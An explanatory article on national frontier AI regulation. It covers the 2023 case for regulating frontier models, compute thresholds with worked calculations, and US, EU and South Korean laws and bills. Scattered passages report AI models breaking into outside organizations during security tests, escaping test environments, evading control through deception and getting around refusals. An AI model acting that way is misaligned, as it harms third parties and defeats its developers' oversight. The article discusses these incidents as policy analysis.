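# National Regulation of Frontier AI and Its Relation to International Institutions

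## What frontier AI regulation is, and the laws and bills that carry it

Frontier AI regulation consists of government rules, proposed or enacted, that impose binding public-safety duties on companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. The duties apply to the developer and the model itself, often from training onward, whether the model is used in a hospital, a bank or a search engine. Researchers gave the idea its present form in 2023. By early December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three US states had adopted laws containing some version of it. The US Congress had more than half a dozen bills and drafts but had passed none of them.

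### Models, compute and weights

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known kind. To build one, a developer has the model predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the next batch slightly better. This training produces skill at translation, programming, summarizing and multi-step reasoning, and because the skills are so broad, one model can support thousands of unrelated products.

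Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the standard type of language model a rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it from the training plan, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

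A finished model is, in practice, a large file of weights. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and gives customers access through a website or programming interface can log what they do, filter their requests, and change or withdraw the model. If the company instead publishes the file, making the model "open-weight", anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and train it further, and the company cannot recall it. Researchers and small firms value this freedom, but it makes open-weight models the hardest case for a safety regulator.

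### The case that researchers made in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (July 2023), is the best-known early case for regulation. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its four examples of such capabilities are letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, carrying out cyberattacks on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception.

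This definition uses the word "could" so that duties begin before anyone has shown a given model to be dangerous, because several of the practices the paper recommends, such as assessing risk before training, only make sense at that stage. The paper suggests using models that advance the state of the art as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and initially identifying those models by the very large amount of compute used to train them. It acknowledges that the definition is too imprecise for a statute, and that good data and better algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

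The definition also excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Developers of narrow tools like this know what they are for, while developers of foundation models may not. Harm from the narrow tools is therefore intended or at least foreseeable, and Anderljung and colleagues thought existing or more targeted laws could address it better.

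They used "severe risk" to mean significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. US lawmakers have since set numerical thresholds for the idea, which they call "catastrophic risk." According to a summary from Trahan's office, the term in the July text of the FRONTIER Act covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

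Without the words "single incident," a long run of small harms could legally count as a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, compared an earlier federal draft with the state laws and noted that the draft lacked those words. Biased hiring software, copyright disputes and lost jobs fall outside the definition however the drafters word it. Anderljung and colleagues described frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy portfolio and wrote that governments should also deal urgently with the risks of current systems.

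The argument then runs through three problems, and each of them disables a familiar tool of product safety.

The paper describes an "unexpected capabilities problem" that makes testing less reliable. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's overall prediction error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will gain. A skill can also go unnoticed in a finished model until a user finds the right prompt, connects the model to other software or trains it a little further. Passing tests at release is therefore weaker evidence of a model's safety than passing a crash test is of a car's, because users may still uncover new capabilities after the model is released.

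If the developer does find the dangerous skill, it usually adds a safeguard, but the model may still cause harm once deployed, which is called the deployment safety problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals, and a model may also behave in ways that nobody asked for. Developers can rarely remove the skill altogether, because harmful and valuable uses draw on the same ability. A model that helps a programmer find a flaw in her own code can also help an intruder find one in someone else's. Anderljung and colleagues allowed that, in this example, defenders might gain more than attackers in the end if they patch their systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

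Regulators can usually recall an unsafe product as a last resort, but the proliferation problem removes that option. Capabilities can spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, a thief copies them, or a competitor builds an equivalent model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks people were sharing them openly online. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. The three problems also make each other worse. If a developer misses a dangerous capability and then releases the weights, a regulator who learns of it a month later can't recall the model.

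On this view, rules for single sectors will miss the danger. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool and a banking regulator can examine a credit model, because each has a defined use and a firm that answers for it. But foundation models reach the public through general-purpose channels, and a single model may underlie both of those products and thousands of others. Developers also make the decisions that matter most for severe risk (how large a model to train, what to test for, whether to release the weights) before there is any use to inspect. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen will not seek a health regulator's approval. Anderljung and colleagues therefore called for intervention at every stage of a model's life, during development, at deployment and afterward.

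Those who would rather regulate uses of AI reasonably argue that most harm happens in particular settings, where a specialist regulator knows far more than an AI office would, and that a duty on the model burdens every harmless application along with the rare dangerous one. This seems right for a misread scan or an unfair loan refusal, and nothing in the 2023 paper requires taking those cases away from the sector regulators. The disagreement is about the small class of harms in which the user is hostile or the model itself acts without instruction, where the developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm. People's views on frontier regulation depend largely on how much weight they give to that class.

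Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks. The first was safety standards, which experts, companies and public bodies would develop together and revise quickly as the technology changed. The second was visibility for regulators through registration, reports and protection for whistleblowers, since an agency that does not know who is training what cannot tell whether its standards fit. The third was a way to secure compliance. The options ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with the power to penalize, to a license required before deploying a model, or possibly before developing one. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They also warned against both overregulation that stifles innovation and rules that arrive too late.

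Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, a research lab tied to the AI company Cohere, and a ninth had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities and policy institutes, and the paper carries a notice that no author's employer had endorsed it. Company researchers knew things about frontier models in 2023 that outsiders did not, but their employers also stood to gain from rules that large firms could meet but small ones could not. That interest is a good reason to scrutinize licensing more closely than, say, incident reports, though it does not refute the three problems, which depend on technical evidence.

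The paper left open which of these tasks national governments should take on and which belong to international bodies. A companion paper took up that question the same month.

### From forecast to incident reports

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the foundation models then in use "do not yet appear to possess" capabilities that could cause severe harm, but they asked regulators to assume that the next generation might. A skeptic could accept all three problems and still reply that no existing model raised them.

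That reply is much harder to make now. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that leading models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. More recent evidence comes from real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported dozens of recent cases in which models escaped a test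 environment and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Models now also help build their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure about its own product, and it doesn't measure how much of the research Claude did. The increase explains why recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human involvement, went from a theoretical worry in 2023 to a defined term in draft legislation.

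The change shows in what developers ask for. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On November 30, 2026 he published an outline of possible legislation that would let the government block models it deems unsafe. The outline also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop a more advanced one. He added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

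People still dispute what the incidents prove. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach occurred in an internal evaluation "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation," in a statement that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes from Roll Call. The test called for attacks, and the model attacked something outside the test. This is strong evidence of capability and poor containment, but weaker evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use. The break-in was also far less severe than an incident that kills fifty people.

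There is no agreement on whether such systems could end in disaster. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. President Donald Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax," according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). Nobody has a method for settling a number like one in four, but the case for regulation does not strictly require one. It requires that the capabilities be real and the safeguards unreliable, and the evidence available in 2026 supports the 2023 paper on both points better than the evidence available in 2023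 did.

### The instruments

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government, until Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm and made them answerable in court. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

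The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024 | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Documentation for general-purpose models, and risk management for the most capable |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 22, 2026 | A general AI law that includes safety duties for very large models |
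| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Adopted | Transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| California SB 813 | 2026 | Signed | A framework for independent verification organizations |
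| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Pending in the Senate | Compulsory federal testing of advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | July 23, 2026 | In House committee | Transparency, outside verification and emergency orders, with limits on state law |
| FRONTIER Act, revision | Outline of November 19, 2026 | Put forward by Trahan without her original Republican co-author | A similar structure that leaves stronger state laws alone |
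| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 23, 2026 | In House committee | A working shutdown capability, and federal power to order its use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Introduced in both houses | A ban on superintelligence |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outline of November 19, text of December 2, 2026 | Discussion draft | Binding federal standards and government testing |
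| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | December 3, 2026 | Newly announced in the Senate | A license before release |
| Anthropic's legislative outline | November 30, 2026 | Company proposal, not a bill | Testing before release and a limit on the speed of self-improvement |

Visibility has made more progress in American law than the other two building blocks. The state frameworks share transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *A View from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). A developer has to explain what it does about catastrophic risk and report when something goes wrong, but it largely decides for itself whether its measures are good enough. The European rules go further, since the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict it. New York's law is not yet in effect. *New York Finalizes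 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

California is already trying to go beyond the model it set. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Random Lengths News reported that on November 18 Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards instead of the companies. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations. They are not law, but they show how far the politics had shifted in the two years since Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

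### The bills before Congress

Sources give conflicting dates for the federal bills because the bills grew out of an earlier draft. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up, and the safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House record shows that the bill was introduced on July 23 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the bill to June, presumably referring to the earlier draft, and counts 11 cosponsors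 by mid-November.

The July text mostly builds on what the states had done, adding outside verification and emergency powers. In exchange, it included a preemption clause, under which federal law would have displaced state law. States could not have placed new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. Companies would have had one set of rules instead of as many as fifty, but states that had already legislated would have had to leave the subject to a Congress with no record of acting on it.

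Trahan changed her proposal after the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her November 19 outline would set a federal minimum by displacing only weaker state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. The change may have lost her Obernolte's support. He had not formally joined the new version by December 4, although Trahan said the two were still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

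Two proposals from early December go further than either version of FRONTIER. The first is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline of it on November 19, and Jacobs's office presented it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft text followed on December 2 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The second is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on December 3.

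In the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER share a skeleton: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, an evaluation regime for advanced models, and a government power to block dangerous ones. They part over the middle of the structure. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR requires approval before release. SAFE has government-set standards that models must meet, and it sends government evaluators into the companies, where the other two rely on private verifiers. Hashim rates SAFE the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, which in a divided government may count for as much as its contents. (Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a separate proposal that is also called the SAFE AI Act, for a testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The shared name is a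 coincidence.)

Other bills are narrower or much broader. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, covers only the ability to stop a system and the Homeland Security Department's power to order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu has called it a "common sense idea" that Congress could pass before the session ends. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, predates all the incidents of 2026 and would create a mandatory testing program in the Department of Energy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest, proposing to ban superintelligence and, according to Crowell & Moring, to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Amodei rejects such a stop as infeasible and undesirable. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by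 saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

These bills have little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to start again. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats in the next Congress, but Trump will still be president and has resisted anything that might slow the industry. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should displace state rules. For now, the main federal commitment is a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. It relies largely on internal and external auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors.

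The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in the first weeks of 2027, the standards would not become binding until the summer of 2028.

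## Which models and companies the rules cover

Frontier duties can begin before a model exists, so a statute needs a test that developers can apply to their own plans, not just a reference to "dangerous models". In practice, the test has been a training compute threshold, usually with a second test based on the company's revenue or spending.

### What a definition has to achieve

Anderljung and colleagues devoted an appendix of their 2023 paper to defining which models to regulate, starting from criteria in legal scholarship. A good definition covers every case that needs regulation and no others. It makes clear whether any particular model is covered, takes little effort to check, and is understandable to non-experts, at least in principle. It also has to keep working as the technology advances. Anderljung and colleagues added that developers should know before training whether a planned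 model will be covered, because the rules might govern development as well as release.

These criteria conflict. Lawmakers care about capability, so the most accurate definition would name the dangerous capabilities directly. But because of the unexpected capabilities problem, a developer can't reliably predict them from a training plan. Any criterion a developer can check before training is a proxy, which will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The appendix presents several options and states that none is fully satisfying.

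One option is a list of dangerous capabilities that an expert regulator maintains and can improve with experience, but developers can't tell from the list which training runs are covered. Anderljung and colleagues also feared "regulatory creep," in which officials define the capabilities ever more broadly until the rules burden ordinary development. A legislature could limit this by specifying the factors officials must consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm beyond what would have happened without the model. Those estimates would be very hard to make, and companies would contest them.

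Defining covered models by their capabilities works better when the legal duty begins after training. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the federal government mandatory access to frontier models, but no veto over their release. It defines those models by what they can do, not by a fixed compute threshold, and it also covers systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Testers can apply such a definition to a finished model, but a company can't use it to decide whether it owes the government a risk assessment before training starts.

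The simplest option is a compute threshold, which treats any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute as potentially dangerous. The appendix to Anderljung and colleagues' paper gives 10²⁶ operations as an example. Compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, and developers plan its use carefully because it is so expensive. At 2023 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost close to $100 million or more, so a company that can afford them can probably afford compliance too. The threshold also serves as an exemption, because Anderljung and colleagues wanted small and academic developers to be certain that the rules did not apply to them.

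Another approach compares each new model with the most capable one that testers have shown to be safe. Anything weaker is exempt, and the threshold rises whenever a stronger model passes. But it is hard to judge which models are weaker, because a new model may use less compute and less data than the safe one and still be more dangerous if its developer found a better algorithm or a cleaner dataset. The regulator would have to know which differences matter, and the information needed to judge that is sensitive and hard to interpret. This option has also become less practical since the incidents of 2026, which make it harder to say which leading models count as safe.

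Finally, a legislature could keep the compute threshold but use a formula to lower it as new models get better results on standardized benchmarks from the same compute, much as US statutes adjust dollar amounts for inflation. No law or bill compared below has such a formula.

All of these options also depend on the term "foundation model," which is vague at the edges. Text from across the web is clearly broad training data and weather records clearly are not, but many datasets fall in between. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Trahan's office, keeps the usual broad wording and also requires that the model be designed for "generality of output." Judges routinely interpret terms like these. Today's largest language models clearly qualify, so the disputes will be over large scientific models.

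### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate a planned model's training compute with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and then compare the result with the legal threshold. The factor of six arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterward takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many large models use a fraction of the network for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them per token, N is 50 billion.

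Take two hypothetical models. The larger has 1 trillion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The smaller has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The larger model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in California, New York, South Korea and the FRONTIER Act, and so also the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The smaller model exceeds neither, although it was trained on more text. It would still count as a general-purpose model in the EU, where the Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ operations as the main indicator, so its developer would have to meet the documentation requirements but not the risk-management ones.

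The larger model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold by only a fifth. If its developer stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the American duties would no longer apply, though the model would be slightly worse. Any sharp threshold encourages developers to stay just below it, so a company close to it has good reason to calculate its total early.

Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer could publish a model just below the compute threshold and someone else could train it past the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below any threshold, a range that would include the smaller model here. The FRONTIER Act instead counts the compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. The Act is less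 clear about a startup that lightly adjusts a published model already above 10²⁶. On one reading, the startup has now "trained" a frontier model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

### How the line erodes

A fixed number of operations buys more capability each year, because researchers find better algorithms and training methods. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years, the capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

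10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

By then, the smaller model, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, would be well beyond the capability lawmakers had in mind when they chose 10²⁶, yet it would still fall below both thresholds. At the same rate, the European threshold, which is ten times lower, would keep covering models of a given capability for about two years longer.

Threefold a year is a reasonable central figure, but researchers are far from agreeing on it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. After three years at the slow end of that range, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵, and at the fast end about 7 × 10²³. Dario Amodei guessed in a January 2025 essay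 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year, which would give 1.6 × 10²⁴.

These figures are averages and may not hold for every size of model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain depends on scale and that small models improved far more slowly than the headline rates imply. If this is right, small models will match older frontier models later than the simple division suggests. Only the speed of the erosion is in dispute, and a threshold that a legislature revisits every two or three years could be out by a factor of five or a hundred.

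The 6ND formula covers only the initial training on text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards its successes. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training the model on them takes about six more. If the smaller model worked through 3 trillion tokens of practice problems, that would add 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and bring its total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both explicitly count reinforcement learning. A developer that reported only its initial training run would be breaking the rule, but a regulator would need access to internal records to notice.

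No training threshold counts inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. Developers can make an unchanged model perform much better by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. A million tokens of reasoning on the larger model takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-millionth of 10²⁶. Even if a statute added inference to the total, a single task would add a negligible amount compared with the training run.

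### The tests compared

| Instrument | Compute test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk; the Commission may designate smaller models | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later training | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual gross revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual gross revenue for large developers |
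| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, set by decree | None for the safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), base tier | More than 10²⁶, including later training | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Same | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Same | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
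| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that American bills tend to follow the high compute threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The European threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and officials can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. This arrangement comes closest to the mix sought in the 2023 appendix, because compute gives a quick answer in advance and a judgment about capability can correct it afterward. However, companies below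 the threshold are less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, but the July text lets this official only raise them. Rising efficiency is mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold, because dangerous capabilities become available with less compute, and lowering it would take another act of Congress. Allowing only increases protects small companies from regulatory creep and makes sense for dollar thresholds, which inflation erodes. For compute thresholds, it rules out the correction that Anderljung and colleagues thought would be needed.

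By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires the Homeland Security Secretary to update its definitions every year, in either direction, based on factors including the technology's capabilities and how its weights are made available. Its starting test measures compute in dollars, so it weakens as computing gets cheaper. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the larger model costs roughly $167 million. If the price of computing halves, the same model costs about $83 million and falls below the threshold. Better algorithms also weaken a dollar test.

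Revenue thresholds are meant to exempt small firms, but they can also exempt well-funded companies with little revenue. The federal draft of June 2026 placed its binding requirements on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no product for sale would have been exempt from those requirements. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post on the bill, calls this the "Ilya loophole," presumably after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose next company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

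The July text closes the gap for the base tier, where any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must meet transparency requirements and report incidents, regardless of revenue. The gap remains in the upper tiers, which set minimums for both revenue and spending. A company that spent $20 billion on development and sold nothing would stay in the base tier, without the published safety framework and yearly audit required of a competitor with a modest product. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) avoids this by requiring a company to meet only one of the two minimums. According to the blog post, roughly five companies would be in the top tier.

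An earlier version of Anthropic's proposal suggested thresholds on the order of $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The 2026 version raises the revenue threshold fivefold and adds the 10²⁵ compute threshold. It also says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The company has since circulated a draft bill in Congress, which a spokesperson said represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) uses the framework's financial thresholds to describe whom the rules would cover. Anthropic easily exceeds all of these thresholds, so the choice among them affects its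 smaller rivals far more.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

If compute is too unreliable a proxy, lawmakers could instead base the rules' scope on the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the few businesses that do frontier development on the largest scale. A law could identify these businesses by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. The duties would then cover the company's conduct as a whole.

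One argument for an entity test, which covers companies rather than individual models, is that some of the risk comes from how a company operates. Its security against theft, its use of unreleased models and its supervision of automated research all matter for public safety, and none of them is a property of one model. Bank supervisors similarly examine the institution as well as its products. Another argument is that an entity test holds up better as methods change. When the industry shifts money from initial training to reinforcement learning or inference, a compute threshold written for the old method starts to miss some of the development it was meant to cover, but the spending still shows up in the company's accounts. An entity test also avoids covering a university group or startup that happens to train one large model.

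That last advantage is also the main objection to entity rules. The smaller hypothetical model would cost about $12.5 million to train at the cloud price assumed above, and with threefold yearly progress, a run of that size would match today's 10²⁶ in a little over two years. The company behind it might have only a few dozen employees, and a rule limited to companies with billion-dollar budgets would miss it. This is a new form of the proliferation problem from the 2023 paper. Supporters of entity rules can answer that the largest companies will reach any dangerous capability first, so regulating them gives everyone else some warning. That answer is fair if somebody acts on the warning.

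Spending tests can also cover companies that don't develop frontier models. A retailer could spend $1 billion a year on recommendation software alone, which is why Anthropic's framework also requires a model above 10²⁵. Companies can also rearrange their accounts more easily than their training runs, so most of the American texts count affiliates together to stop a developer from avoiding the rules by splitting itself up. The FRONTIER Act's July definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary." Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, although this is probably a drafting mistake. The Kill Switch Act uses the conventional wording, which doesn't require an intermediary.

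California, New York and the FRONTIER Act combine two tests. Compute determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and its finances determine how much it has to do. This seems sensible, since a short report costs little even for a small laboratory, while a standing outside assessment is expensive. But the compute threshold still exempts any developer below 10²⁶ operations from all three, however rich it is.

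### Models used only inside the company

A developer usually has its most capable model for weeks or months before customers do, and rules that begin at release would not cover that period. During that time, its engineers may use the model to write code or run experiments, and thieves may try to steal it. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

SB 53 partly covers companies' internal use of their models. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from extensive internal use, and the company must send the state periodic summaries of its assessments. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring a framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists internal use among the activities that an emergency order could suspend. Under Anthropic's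 framework, risk reports would cover every model a company serves to customers, plus any "substantially riskier" ones it uses in-house. The developer itself would decide which models are substantially riskier, at least at first. A full system card, which describes a model's tests and limits, would come only with general release.

The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether its rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Its duties apply when a provider places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before that point. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, says the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital says models with systemic risk should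 always be subject to the relevant obligations, so there is support for arguing either way about a systemic-risk model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

The Kill Switch Act might not cover the incident its sponsors cite to justify it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, gives the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill, then describes the target as future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue." Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," while the breach started in a test of an unreleased model.

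The text leaves some room to argue that the bill covers unreleased models. It defines a covered technology by its development cost, and only the definition of a covered company requires offering the technology to others. A company that already qualifies through its released products might therefore have to keep a shutdown capability for its unreleased models too. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has left that environment. But the revenue test supports the opposite reading, because it is based on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and an unreleased model has earned nothing. The Secretary could settle these questions in the first yearly update of the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment.

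## The safety standards developers must meet

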